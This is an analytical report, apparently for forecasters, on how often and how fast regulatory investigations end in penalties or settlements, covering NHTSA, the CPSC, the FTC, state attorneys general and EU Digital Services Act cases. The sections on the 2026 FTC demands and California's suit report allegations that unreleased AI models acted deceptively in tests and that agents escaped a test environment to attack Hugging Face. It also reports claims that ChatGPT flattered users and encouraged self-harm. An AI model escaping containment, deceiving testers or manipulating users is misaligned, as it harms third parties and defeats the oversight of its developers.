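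A serious defect can lead to a recall without a penalty if the company reports it promptly. The best sign of a coming penalty is evidence that the company knew about the problem long before it told NHTSA.

The size of a penalty depends partly on how NHTSA divides up the violations. In 2015 the legal maximum was $35 million for a related series of violations, and Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Announces Record Setting Civil Penalty in Consent Order With Chrysler* (2015) describes how NHTSA reached $105 million by combining three series, each at the maximum.

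Companies often pay much less than the announced penalty. Takata, whose airbag inflators could explode, owed $70 million in cash and would owe another $130 million if it broke its commitments or if NHTSA found further violations (Automotive Fleet, *Takata Civil Penalty Could Reach $200M*, 2015). It paid two installments of $10 million and then went bankrupt. NHTSA has since received less than $200,000 from the bankruptcy estate, so it has collected about a tenth of the largest penalty in its history.

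A consent order's requirements can matter more than its penalty. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Ford had to build a system for analyzing safety data and a laboratory for testing low-voltage electronics, and to review its recalls from the previous three years. NHTSA deferred $55 million of Ford's $165 million penalty and tied $45 million to such requirements. Hyundai and Kia each had to hire an outside auditor who reports directly to NHTSA.

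### How many consent orders per hundred investigations

Between January 2009 and May 2021, NHTSA opened 628 investigations, by Damavandi and Astvansh's count, and signed 47 penalty agreements. That is 7.5 agreements per 100 investigations. However, many of the 47 were small settlements with dealers or importers, and forecasters are usually interested in orders against manufacturers.

Counting only the 28 agreements of $1 million or more gives 4.5 per hundred investigations. Leaving out the seven that have no investigation number on NHTSA's list gives 3.3. A reasonable estimate is four consent orders per hundred investigations, with a range of three to seven.

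This estimate counts every settlement of $1 million or more as a consent order and omits orders without a payment. It also assumes that orders from cases opened before 2009 roughly balance those still to come from cases opened by 2021. Neither count of investigations seems to include timeliness queries, although nine of the 28 large agreements came from them. Including those queries would hardly change the result, because NHTSA opens so few.

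The choice of years matters more. NHTSA reached 2.2 large agreements per hundred new investigations from 2009 to 2013, 10.5 in 2014 and 2015, and one from 2016 to 2018. The rate in 2019 and 2020 was almost 11, mainly because NHTSA opened so few new cases while it was settling old ones.

### Why the type of case matters

The average of four per hundred combines types of investigation that lead to agreements at very different rates. Of the 39 agreements from 2014 to 2023, 29 have an investigation number. Nineteen of those came from audit queries, five from timeliness queries, two from recall queries, two from equipment queries and one, Takata's, from an engineering analysis. None came from a preliminary evaluation.

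A preliminary evaluation can lead to a penalty, but the penalty comes later and under a different case number. Hyundai issued its first recall of the engines in its case in 2015. NHTSA opened recall queries into Hyundai and Kia in 2017, and the companies signed their consent orders in November 2020. So the probability that a particular preliminary evaluation will end in a fine should be close to zero, even if the company may eventually pay one.

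Audit queries are very different. NHTSA numbers its cases in order within each year, and the penalty list includes the first three audit queries of 2012, the first four of 2014, three of the first four of 2015, the first four of 2017 and the first five of 2018, for a total of 19 out of 20.

The true share must be lower, because queries that closed without a penalty would leave no trace on the list if they had higher numbers than those listed, or if every query that year closed without one. But even with 20 more queries that closed without a penalty, the share would be 48%. About half of the 19 cases also involved dealers or a rental company with unrepaired recalled vehicles, which is easier to prove than a late recall.

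These figures are relevant to the open audit query into Tesla's late crash reports, because NHTSA has punished late reporting before. They are less relevant to the query into how Tesla certified the Cybercab, because none of the 19 closely matches it.

Penalties from audit queries usually take a long time. Of the five companies whose queries NHTSA opened in 2018, Mercedes-Benz settled in December 2019, Daimler Trucks a year later and Diono in January 2021. Volvo Group settled in January 2023 and Zipcar in October 2023, at least four years after their queries opened. General Motors settled faster, during a public scandal over its ignition switches. NHTSA opened a timeliness query into the company in 2014 and had a signed agreement by May 16 of that year.

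### Consumer products and the duty to report

Penalties from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers most household products, also depend on what a company knew and when. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must notify the commission immediately if they have information that reasonably suggests a product breaks a safety rule, poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Potomac Law Group's *New CPSC Takes Shape* puts the deadline at 24 hours and warns that a company can incur a penalty by waiting to find the root cause, even in good faith.

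A company that reports a problem can use the Fast Track program, which the commission introduced in 1995. If the company recalls the product quickly, staff skip their preliminary determination of whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard. In other defect cases, staff make that determination and then negotiate a corrective action plan with the company. The commission can order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the company can challenge the order in court.

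The public normally learns of a Consumer Product Safety Commission case when it produces a recall, a warning, a lawsuit or a penalty, so unfinished cases are hard for outsiders to see. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the commission must give a company notice and a chance to comment before it releases information about a possible hazard.

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could count the hidden cases because it had access to the commission's case system. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) found 1,000 active defect investigations from 2016 to 2019, of which 131 (13%) led to a voluntary corrective action. By comparison, 54% of closed NHTSA investigations had a recall.

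The two rates are not directly comparable. "Active" cases include some that had not finished, so the final share will be higher. The 131 also seem to exclude Fast Track recalls, since GAO measured how long staff took to reach a preliminary determination in each case, and Fast Track recalls skip that step. The CPSC coordinated 259 voluntary recalls in fiscal 2019 alone, so most recalls must have come through another route. The CPSC had about 1,000 active cases over four years, while NHTSA opened around 30 a year, which suggests that the CPSC investigates many weak cases that NHTSA would drop before opening a file.

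Of the 131 cases, 78 took more than three months just to reach the preliminary determination, and six took more than a year. Contested cases were much slower. GAO counted only six attempts to order a recall since 2010. Most lasted more than a year, and one lasted almost seven years.

### Recalls, warnings and penalties at the CPSC

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced 219 recalls in 2021, including one of Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund. It announced 422 in 2025. CPSC gives a figure of 542 for 2025 because it also counts safety warnings it issued on its own. Don Mays, a product-safety consultant, notes that there would have been 541 recalls if every company named in a warning had cooperated.

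GAO counted six warnings between 2010 and late 2020, but there were about 120 in 2025 alone. Counting "recalls and warnings" as recalls would therefore include more than 100 cases that year in which the company did not agree to a recall. The commission's totals for 2024 are inconsistent. CPSC (2025) reported 369 recalls and warnings for 2024, but the commission's later statement that 542 was a 32% increase implies about 410.

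Civil penalties are much rarer than recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) imposed 59 from 2010 to 2019, about six a year, or roughly two per hundred recalls based on the number of recalls in 2019. The median penalty for late reporting was $3.05 million in fiscal years 2013 to 2017 (Arnold & Porter (2018)). Recent penalties have been larger. In 2026, Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to immediately report a fall hazard with its Horizon treadmills (CPSC). The maximum is now $17.15 million for a related series of violations (Beveridge & Diamond, *CPSC Compliance*).

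Most of an announced penalty may also be uncollectible. The Justice Department suspended all but $100,000 of a roughly $16 million penalty against Royal Sovereign, an air-conditioner company that had shut down (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The case of Shimano, a bicycle parts maker, shows how long the process can take. Commission staff alleged that between 2013 and 2022 the company received thousands of warranty claims about cranksets that could separate and break, along with dozens of injury reports, some involving broken bones. Shimano recalled the cranksets on September 21, 2023, and 902 days later, on March 11, 2026, the commission provisionally accepted an $11.5 million settlement in which the company admitted no violation. Shimano also agreed to maintain a compliance program and submit annual reports, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc.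 Agree to Settle* (2026).

Before the recall, Shimano had also made nine rounds of manufacturing and design changes to reduce the problem. Staff cited these changes as evidence that the company knew enough to report the problem. A company that improves a product without telling the regulator why can therefore make a later penalty more likely.

### Penalties under different administrations

Safety Research & Strategies argued in *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats* (2019) that NHTSA's penalties depend on which party is in power, with Republican administrations finding few violations worth pursuing. The record at the time supported this. In almost three years under Donald Trump, up to mid-December 2019, companies had agreed to less than $200,000 in penalties.

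Over the next 13 months, NHTSA issued orders worth more than $260 million against Mercedes-Benz, Daimler Trucks, Hyundai, Kia and others. It reached ten agreements worth $262 million in Trump's first term and ten worth $304 million under Joe Biden. The years 2014 and 2015, when NHTSA was heavily criticized over General Motors and Takata, stand out far more than any difference between the parties.

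Cases can also outlast an administration. NHTSA opened the Volvo Group query under Trump and settled it under Biden. The agency does not appear to have announced a large consent order against a car maker since Ford's in November 2024, but it also signed no agreement above $1 million between November 2016 and December 2019. The current gap is therefore only weak evidence that penalties have stopped, although staff losses since 2025 could prolong it.

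At the CPSC, the chair's priorities seem to have affected penalties more directly. Three of the four commissioners told GAO that staff would pursue more civil penalties if the chair signaled they were a priority. The commission accepted nine penalty settlements from 2016 to late 2020, which implies about 50 in the six years before. Under Alexander Hoehn-Saric, who led the agency during Biden's presidency, the commission assessed $52.4 million in penalties in 12 months (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.5 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violations*). The commission then reached two settlements in fiscal 2025.

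That drop coincided with a change of control at the commission. Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and the only other Republican resigned in August, leaving Peter Feldman as acting chairman and sole commissioner. Before the resignation, the two Republicans had voted to delegate nearly all of the commission's authority to the chairman. As of April 2026, no court had ruled on whether this was legal, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026). Feldman was still acting chairman in late October (CPSC (2026)).

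Enforcement has since picked up. Clorox settled a late-reporting case in January 2026, before Shimano and Johnson did. The Justice Department sued Stanley Black & Decker in December 2025, alleging that it reported two hazards late (Gilbert, *DOJ Files Complaint Against Stanley Black & Decker for Alleged Violations*). In 2026 the commission brought its first lawsuit over an imminent hazard in almost 40 years (Arnold & Porter, *CPSC Invokes Section 12 for the First Time Since 1987*, 2026).

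The commission also plans to review every recall, including Fast Track recalls, for late reporting, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026). With more than 400 recalls a year, a 2% penalty rate would mean eight or more settlements annually. Only three from 2026 (Clorox, Shimano and Johnson) are clearly on record, so a company that recalls a product now probably has a chance of a penalty closer to 1% than to 2%, unless there is evidence that it delayed its report.

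## Consumer-protection cases by the FTC and US states

There is no true base rate for how FTC investigations end, because the agency keeps most of them secret, including those that staff drop. GAO had the inside access to count the Consumer Product Safety Commission's nonpublic cases, but nobody has published an equivalent count for the FTC.

State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, are more open than the FTC. Many announce that they are investigating a famous company, but they seldom announce that they have stopped.

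### Counts of FTC actions and closing letters

The best official count is in GAO's *Internet Privacy* (2019). The FTC filed 101 enforcement actions over internet privacy between July 2008 and June 2018, and nearly all ended in settlements. In most of these cases the FTC imposed no civil penalty.

The settlement share of close to 100% applies only to cases that the FTC chose to bring, not to all its investigations. By the time the commissioners vote on a complaint, staff have finished investigating and have often agreed on terms with the company, so the FTC often announces the complaint and the settlement together. The chance that an investigation ends in a settlement depends on how many investigations the FTC conducted to produce the 101 actions. It would be about one half if there were 200 investigations and about one fifth if there were 500.

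The closing letters have the opposite bias, since each records a case that ended without an order. Few concern technology, but those that do give an idea of why staff close cases. In November 2014 the FTC closed an investigation of Verizon, which had shipped internet routers with an outdated form of encryption switched on by default. By then Verizon had corrected the routers still in its warehouses and urged customers with older ones to change the setting. In August 2015 the agency closed an investigation of the bank Morgan Stanley, where an employee had taken data about wealthy clients. Staff noted that the bank had a policy limiting access to the data and had quickly fixed the faulty control that let the employee get around the policy.

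Combining the two records doesn't help estimate a base rate, because the 101 actions cover one subject over ten years, while the 713 published letters cover every kind of consumer case.

### Investigations that became public early

Some FTC investigations become public before they end, because someone leaks a demand, the company tells its investors, or the agency confirms an investigation already in the news. These investigations are closer to what a forecaster needs, since outsiders knew of them before anyone knew the result. The table gives five well-known examples and is not a complete list.

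| Company and subject | First public sign | Public result | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: sharing of users' data | FTC confirmation, March 26, 2018 | $5 billion penalty, July 24, 2019 | 485 |
| Twitter: phone numbers used for advertising | Company filing, August 3, 2020 | $150 million penalty, May 25, 2022 | 660 |
| Rite Aid: facial recognition in stores | Reuters report on the cameras, July 28, 2020 | Five-year ban, December 19, 2023 | 1,239 |
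| Evolv: claims about AI weapons scanners | Company statement, October 2023 | Settlement, November 26, 2024 | about 410 |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Leaked demand, July 13, 2023 | None announced | 1,241 by December 5, 2026 |

All four investigations with a public result ended in an order, after a median of about 570 days. The 100% rate reflects which outcomes become public. Outsiders can't tell an investigation the FTC has quietly dropped from one that is still going, so a list like this can contain orders and apparently open cases but hardly ever a closure. The durations are also rough, because they are counted from when the public first heard something, which may have been before or after staff began work.

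The payments fit the legal rule that a first offense of ordinary deception carries no civil penalty. Facebook and Twitter paid because they were already under FTC orders, from 2012 and 2011. Rite Aid was under a 2010 order but had filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement and paid nothing. Evolv had no earlier order and also paid nothing, although it had to let some school customers cancel their contracts.

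### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

On July 13, 2023, *The Washington Post* published a 20-page civil investigative demand the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether the company had used unfair or deceptive practices in data security, or had harmed people's reputations through ChatGPT's false statements about them. It asked for records of complaints and details of a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' chat titles and payment information.

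The FTC has announced no complaint, order or closing letter in its OpenAI investigation. Either the investigation is still open after more than three years, which is as long as the slowest finished case in the table took, or it ended without an announcement. An unannounced ending became more likely in July 2025, when the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review all investigations begun under the previous administration, including this one. The review was meant to make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

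The outcome of the case is currently unknown and should be recorded that way. Counting it as open would inflate the estimated duration of FTC investigations if the case has closed, and counting it as closed without action would be a guess.

### The 2025 orders to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC sent orders under section 6(b) to Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The agency asked how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they approve characters, how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The commissioners voted 3-0 for the inquiry, which the agency called a study.

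Such a study normally ends with a report. The FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to provide information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, almost four years later. A study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year, from January 2024 to January 2025. Neither led directly to an order against the companies, because a study can't end that way. The probability that the FTC's 2025 chatbot inquiry will itself end in a fine is therefore close to zero.

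The FTC may still use what it learns from the study to decide whom to investigate, which can lead to a separate case. OpenAI received a civil investigative demand 13 months after it received one of the seven orders, but the demand covered different matters, and there is no public evidence that the study prompted it.

### Rite Aid and the cases about AI claims

The Rite Aid order concerned the pharmacy chain's use of AI facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused customers who had done nothing wrong. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system by the time Reuters reported on it, more than three years before the order.

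In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were federal lawsuits against businesses that promised buyers easy income from online stores supposedly run with AI. The other two cases settled the same day. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making claims it couldn't support. Rytr, whose software writes text, agreed to stop selling a tool for writing customer reviews. The FTC said the tool added specific details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews.

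The commissioners approved the Rytr complaint three to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who voted no, objected that the agency was punishing a company for a tool with legitimate uses because some customers might misuse it. The order became final in December 2024. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, citing the AI Action Plan and concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

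A count of how investigations end would include Rytr's consent order, but a count of companies still bound by one would leave Rytr out because the order was withdrawn. FTC orders normally run for 20 years, and withdrawals are rare enough to ignore in older data. For an order against an AI company, there is a real chance of withdrawal whenever the White House changes hands.

Ferguson's commission continued to pursue AI companies over false claims about what their products could do. It made the DoNotPay order final in February 2025, and that April it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. Such claims were grounds for an order under both chairs, but Ferguson's commission did not accept the theory that a company is liable for what customers might do with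 its tool.

In another disputed case, the FTC announced on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app, over risks to young users. The commissioners approved the referral 3-0 at a closed meeting in which Ferguson and the other Republican, Melissa Holyoak, took no part. Ferguson stated his opposition separately, and the Justice Department brought no suit in the months that followed. His opposition was a sign that the referral might not lead to a lawsuit.

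### The 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that it also planned to compel testimony from executives and send demands to other AI organizations. The demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models broke into outside websites or acted deceptively during tests.

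The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is unusually visible. The agency said it was investigating the companies as part of a probe begun that summer, and two weeks later a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC may find it more awkward to silently close an investigation it has confirmed than one that was leaked.

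Based on the four finished cases in the table, a result would come around the spring of 2028, about 570 days after the public learned of the probe, though four cases are weak evidence for a date. The result may come sooner, because Curi reports that Ferguson co-chairs a White House task force on advanced AI that had just ordered companies to report incidents immediately.

An order would most likely impose duties without a civil penalty, because neither company was under an earlier FTC order like those that led to penalties for Facebook and Twitter. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the incidents violated consumer-protection law, and it is not obvious that any customer is deceived when a model attacks a stranger's website during a test. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC could compare what the companies told the public about their safeguards with what happened. That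 would be a deception case, a type that has survived the change in FTC leadership.

### Meta, from investigation to settlement

The longest and best-documented state case concerns harm to children on Instagram and Facebook.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2021 | Attorneys general announce a nationwide investigation | |
| October 24, 2023 | States sue in federal and state courts | 705 |
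| August 18, 2026 | The first federal trial of the states' claims begins | 1,029 |
| August 26, 2026 | Meta and the states settle | 8 |

The states' case against Meta took 1,742 days (four years and nine months), counting from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021). The states were investigating whether Meta had broken consumer-protection law by promoting Instagram to young people despite knowing of harm to their health. Their lawsuits also alleged that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13.

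California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in a test case that was supposed to last through October, but the parties settled in the second week. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying the evening before the deal, according to The Journal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on the day it was announced, after a hearing in which she questioned the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The parties had litigated for nearly three years and settled only after the trial began.

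The terms are in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- Meta must silence notifications to them at night and during school hours, hide counts of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
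- It must offer them a feed that no algorithm has personalized, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- It must detect users under 18, remove children under 13 and pay for an independent auditor.
- It may not make misleading statements about its safety features.

Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. As with NHTSA's consent orders, the announced total is a poor estimate of what the company will pay. Most headlines reported $17.1 billion over ten years, but New Jersey's attorney general put the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta owes the other $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent duties and comparable payments, whether through their own settlements,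 through legislation or voluntarily. In that case, the daily limit for teenagers would also fall to one hour and the night block would grow to nine hours. Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

Reports also disagree about how many states settled. California lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, 51 in all, while Bansal and Hendrix count 52. The 29 states in some headlines are those in the federal case, and nine attorneys general had sued in their own states' courts. California's list omits Florida, New Mexico and Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. New Mexico pursued its own case and won an order earlier in August requiring Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce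 harm to young people.

Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation and 51 signed the settlement, so at least nine joined the settlement without having sued that year. A forecast about a single state should therefore allow for the state moving from investigation to settlement without a lawsuit, by signing an agreement that others negotiated.

The settlement did not end the matter either. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their claims, and PPC Land notes that the judgment also preserves claims from certain other state investigations of Meta, identified in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that significant problems remain. Infinite scrolling, for example, is still allowed. The auditor's reports will apparently be confidential, so outsiders may never learn how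 well the new limits work. NHTSA's quarterly recall reports are better in this respect because they show how many cars have been fixed.

### Character.AI and the effect of bankruptcy

Several states began investigating Character.AI after a family filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024, alleging that the company's chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The states found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue the company.

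Character.AI had by then restricted what minors could do on the service, but the states did not consider the matter resolved. They objected that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them. The objection about a future owner applies to any informal fix at a company that may be sold. Ofcom likewise kept its case against X open after X had acted.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice telling the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. The notice reserved the states' right to object but was not a lawsuit (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal information (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids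 Safe*).

On November 24 the states went further and opposed the sale itself. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 objected to the company's plan to sell, without safeguards, the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. The auction was due on December 1.

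Bankruptcy is another way a case can end, though it hardly appears in the vehicle data apart from the parts maker Takata. It leaves a state little reason to seek a large payment, because the state would have to wait alongside the company's other creditors. It also lets states impose conditions faster, because the sale needs the court's approval and a buyer wants to avoid inheriting an investigation. The states had a monitor less than six weeks after the filing, whereas they waited almost five years for an auditor in the Meta case. For a young AI company that is losing money, bankruptcy is a plausible ending that a forecast limited to settlement, judgment and closure would miss.

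### OpenAI and the states

The first state investigation of OpenAI with a known ending concerned the company's plan to restructure itself and had little to do with ChatGPT's users. California examined the plan for a year and a half because a charity controlled the business. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced in October that the attorney general would let the plan go ahead. After long negotiations, OpenAI had made concessions on the use of charitable assets, on giving priority to safety and on staying in California.

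The company needed the state's cooperation, much as driverless-taxi companies need permission to operate. That gave it a reason to agree beyond those it would have in an ordinary consumer case.

The cases about harm to users began in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, the first state to do so. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and the protection of children. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. The eight states used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

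The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told parents and the public that its products were safe while ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions. They also argue that the company designed the chatbot to flatter people and imitate emotion so that they would come to depend on it, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The other accusations are close to those against Meta.

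OpenAI responded that it has built protections for young people that many rivals lack, such as parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months before the suits. So far this matches the investigations of driving software, in which every company changed its product while the case was open. But NHTSA closed some of those cases after the changes, while the states sued OpenAI even after it had changed ChatGPT.

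California followed on November 16 with a case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which don't require it to show that anyone relied on a false advertisement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The FTC is examining similar incidents but has no equivalent of California's public-nuisance law.

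At least ten states had therefore sued OpenAI by December 5, 2026. The eight lawsuits came 123 days after the 42-state investigation was reported, compared with 705 days in the Meta case. (The investigation may have begun before reporters heard of it, and the eight states may not all have belonged to the coalition.) When Meta settled, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat young users.

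However, a lawsuit filed quickly can still take years to end. Meta settled 1,037 days after the states sued, and the same interval from October 14, 2026, would end in August 2029. The Meta agreement might shorten the wait by giving both sides a model for terms. But the suits against OpenAI are in ten state courts, and a trial date in any of them could force a settlement with that state alone. TikTok has already made such a deal with Alabama, paying at least $100 million and accepting usage limits and age checks, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*.

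Party politics is a weaker guide to state cases than it was to the FTC's. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, and both Republican and Democratic states led the Meta case and the objections to Character.AI's sale. State cases can continue when the FTC stops pursuing a theory of harm.

No state is known to have settled with a chatbot company over harm to users. The closest precedents are small. In September 2024, for example, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, over the company's claims that the software's error rate was extremely low. The company paid no penalty and agreed to describe the software's accuracy honestly.

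### How many multistate investigations end in a settlement

Nobody keeps an official count of multistate investigations of technology companies. A short list of the best-known consumer and privacy cases since 2010 gives a rough share:

| Company and subject | Settlement | States' total |
|---|---|---|
| Google: data that Street View cars took from home Wi-Fi networks | March 2013 | $7 million |
| Google: tracking of Safari users | November 2013 | $17 million |
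| Uber: concealed data breach | September 2018 | $148 million |
| Google: location tracking | November 2022 | $391.5 million |
| Meta: harm to children | August 2026 | $12.1 billion guaranteed |
| TikTok: harm to children | Alabama only | at least $100 million |
| Character.AI | none; company bankrupt | |
| OpenAI | none; lawsuits pending | |

Five of the eight cases (63%) ended in a multistate settlement. The other three are unfinished, so the rate among finished cases is 100%. The unfinished TikTok case shows that a famous target and a large coalition do not guarantee a quick end. The states announced that investigation in March 2022, so by December 2026 it had lasted almost exactly as long as the Meta case took from announcement to settlement.

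Both percentages are too high for a newly opened investigation. A settlement brings money and a press release from every participating state, while a coalition that gives up has no reason to publicize it, so people compiling a list afterwards tend to remember the settlements. If the states quietly abandoned five other investigations besides the five they settled, the share for finished cases would be 50%. If they abandoned 15, it would be 25%. The public record doesn't rule out either number.

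The bias is smaller for investigations that were well known before they ended. If the states dropped their case against OpenAI, reporters would eventually ask why, and companies preparing to sell shares have to disclose important legal risks. The bias is larger for obscure companies, because investigations of them may become public only through a settlement.

Court records are public and show dismissals as well as settlements, so once states have sued, a forecaster no longer has to guess how many cases are hidden. Someone could build a proper reference class from state lawsuits against technology companies. For the ten suits against OpenAI, that would be a sounder starting point than any share calculated from investigations.

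## Public proceedings by European and British regulators

The European Commission and Ofcom normally announce an investigation when they open it, so outsiders can count the cases that end badly for the regulator as well as the settlements. Slow cases have not had time to end, however, because the largest platforms' duties under the EU's Digital Services Act began only in August 2023, and the main duties under Britain's Online Safety Act began only in March 2025.

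### The Commission's 16 proceedings

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission direct power over platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. National regulators handle the smaller ones (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission's register, updated on July 24, 2026, lists 15 formal proceedings. In October the Commission opened a sixteenth, against the travel site Booking.com, over fraudulent listings, phishing and paid rankings not clearly labeled as ads (European Commission, *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud*).

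| Company and main subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result so far | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: illegal content, checkmarks, ads, data for researchers | December 18, 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine on part, December 5, 2025; rest open | 718 to the fine |
| TikTok: minors, recommendations, ads, data for researchers | February 19, 2024 | May and October 2025; February, July and November 2026 | Commitments on ads, December 5, 2025; rest open | 655 to the commitments |
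| AliExpress: illegal products | March 14, 2024 | June 2025 | Commitments, June 18, 2025; €550 million fine, July 20, 2026 | 461 to the commitments, 858 to the fine |
| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching videos | April 22, 2024 | none | Commitments, August 5, 2024; closed | 105 |
| Meta: deceptive ads, political content, reporting tools | April 30, 2024 | October 2025; December 2026 | Commitments on reporting tools, November 30, 2026; rest open | 944 to the commitments |
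| Meta: harm to minors | May 16, 2024 | April and July 2026 | Open | 933 so far |
| Temu: illegal products | October 31, 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 28, 2026 | 574 to the fine |
| TikTok: elections | December 17, 2024 | none known | Open | 718 so far |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos: children's access (four cases) | May 27, 2025 | March 2026 | Open | 557 so far |
| X: Grok | January 26, 2026 | none known | Open | 313 so far |
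| Shein: illegal products, addictive design | February 17, 2026 | none known | Open | 291 so far |
| Snapchat: minors | March 26, 2026 | none known | Open | 254 so far |
| Booking.com: fraud | October 21, 2026 | none known | Open | 45 so far |

Open cases are counted to December 5, 2026. The register lists findings by company, not by case, so assigning them to a company's individual cases is partly a judgment. TikTok's July 2026 findings, for example, could belong to the election case. The register also has no entry for findings against XVideos, which is probably an omission, because all four pornography sites are now negotiating with the Commission.

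Six of the 16 proceedings (38%) have produced at least one binding decision. Of the seven decisions, four accepted commitments and three imposed fines totalling €870 million. No proceeding in the register closed without action.

Before opening proceedings, the Commission usually sends a formal request for information. Of the 23 services with such a request in the register, 12 have since faced proceedings, counting Facebook and Instagram separately and including Booking.com. The other 11 include Amazon's store, Apple's App Store and five Google services, and some of them received their first request almost three years ago. A service that receives a request therefore has roughly a 50% chance of facing a formal case, though a request may be a weaker sign than that figure suggests, because the Commission has sent the same questions to many companies at once.

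### X, a case decided in parts

*European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that the Commission sent X a request for information on October 12, 2023. The Commission opened proceedings 67 days later, the first under the Act.

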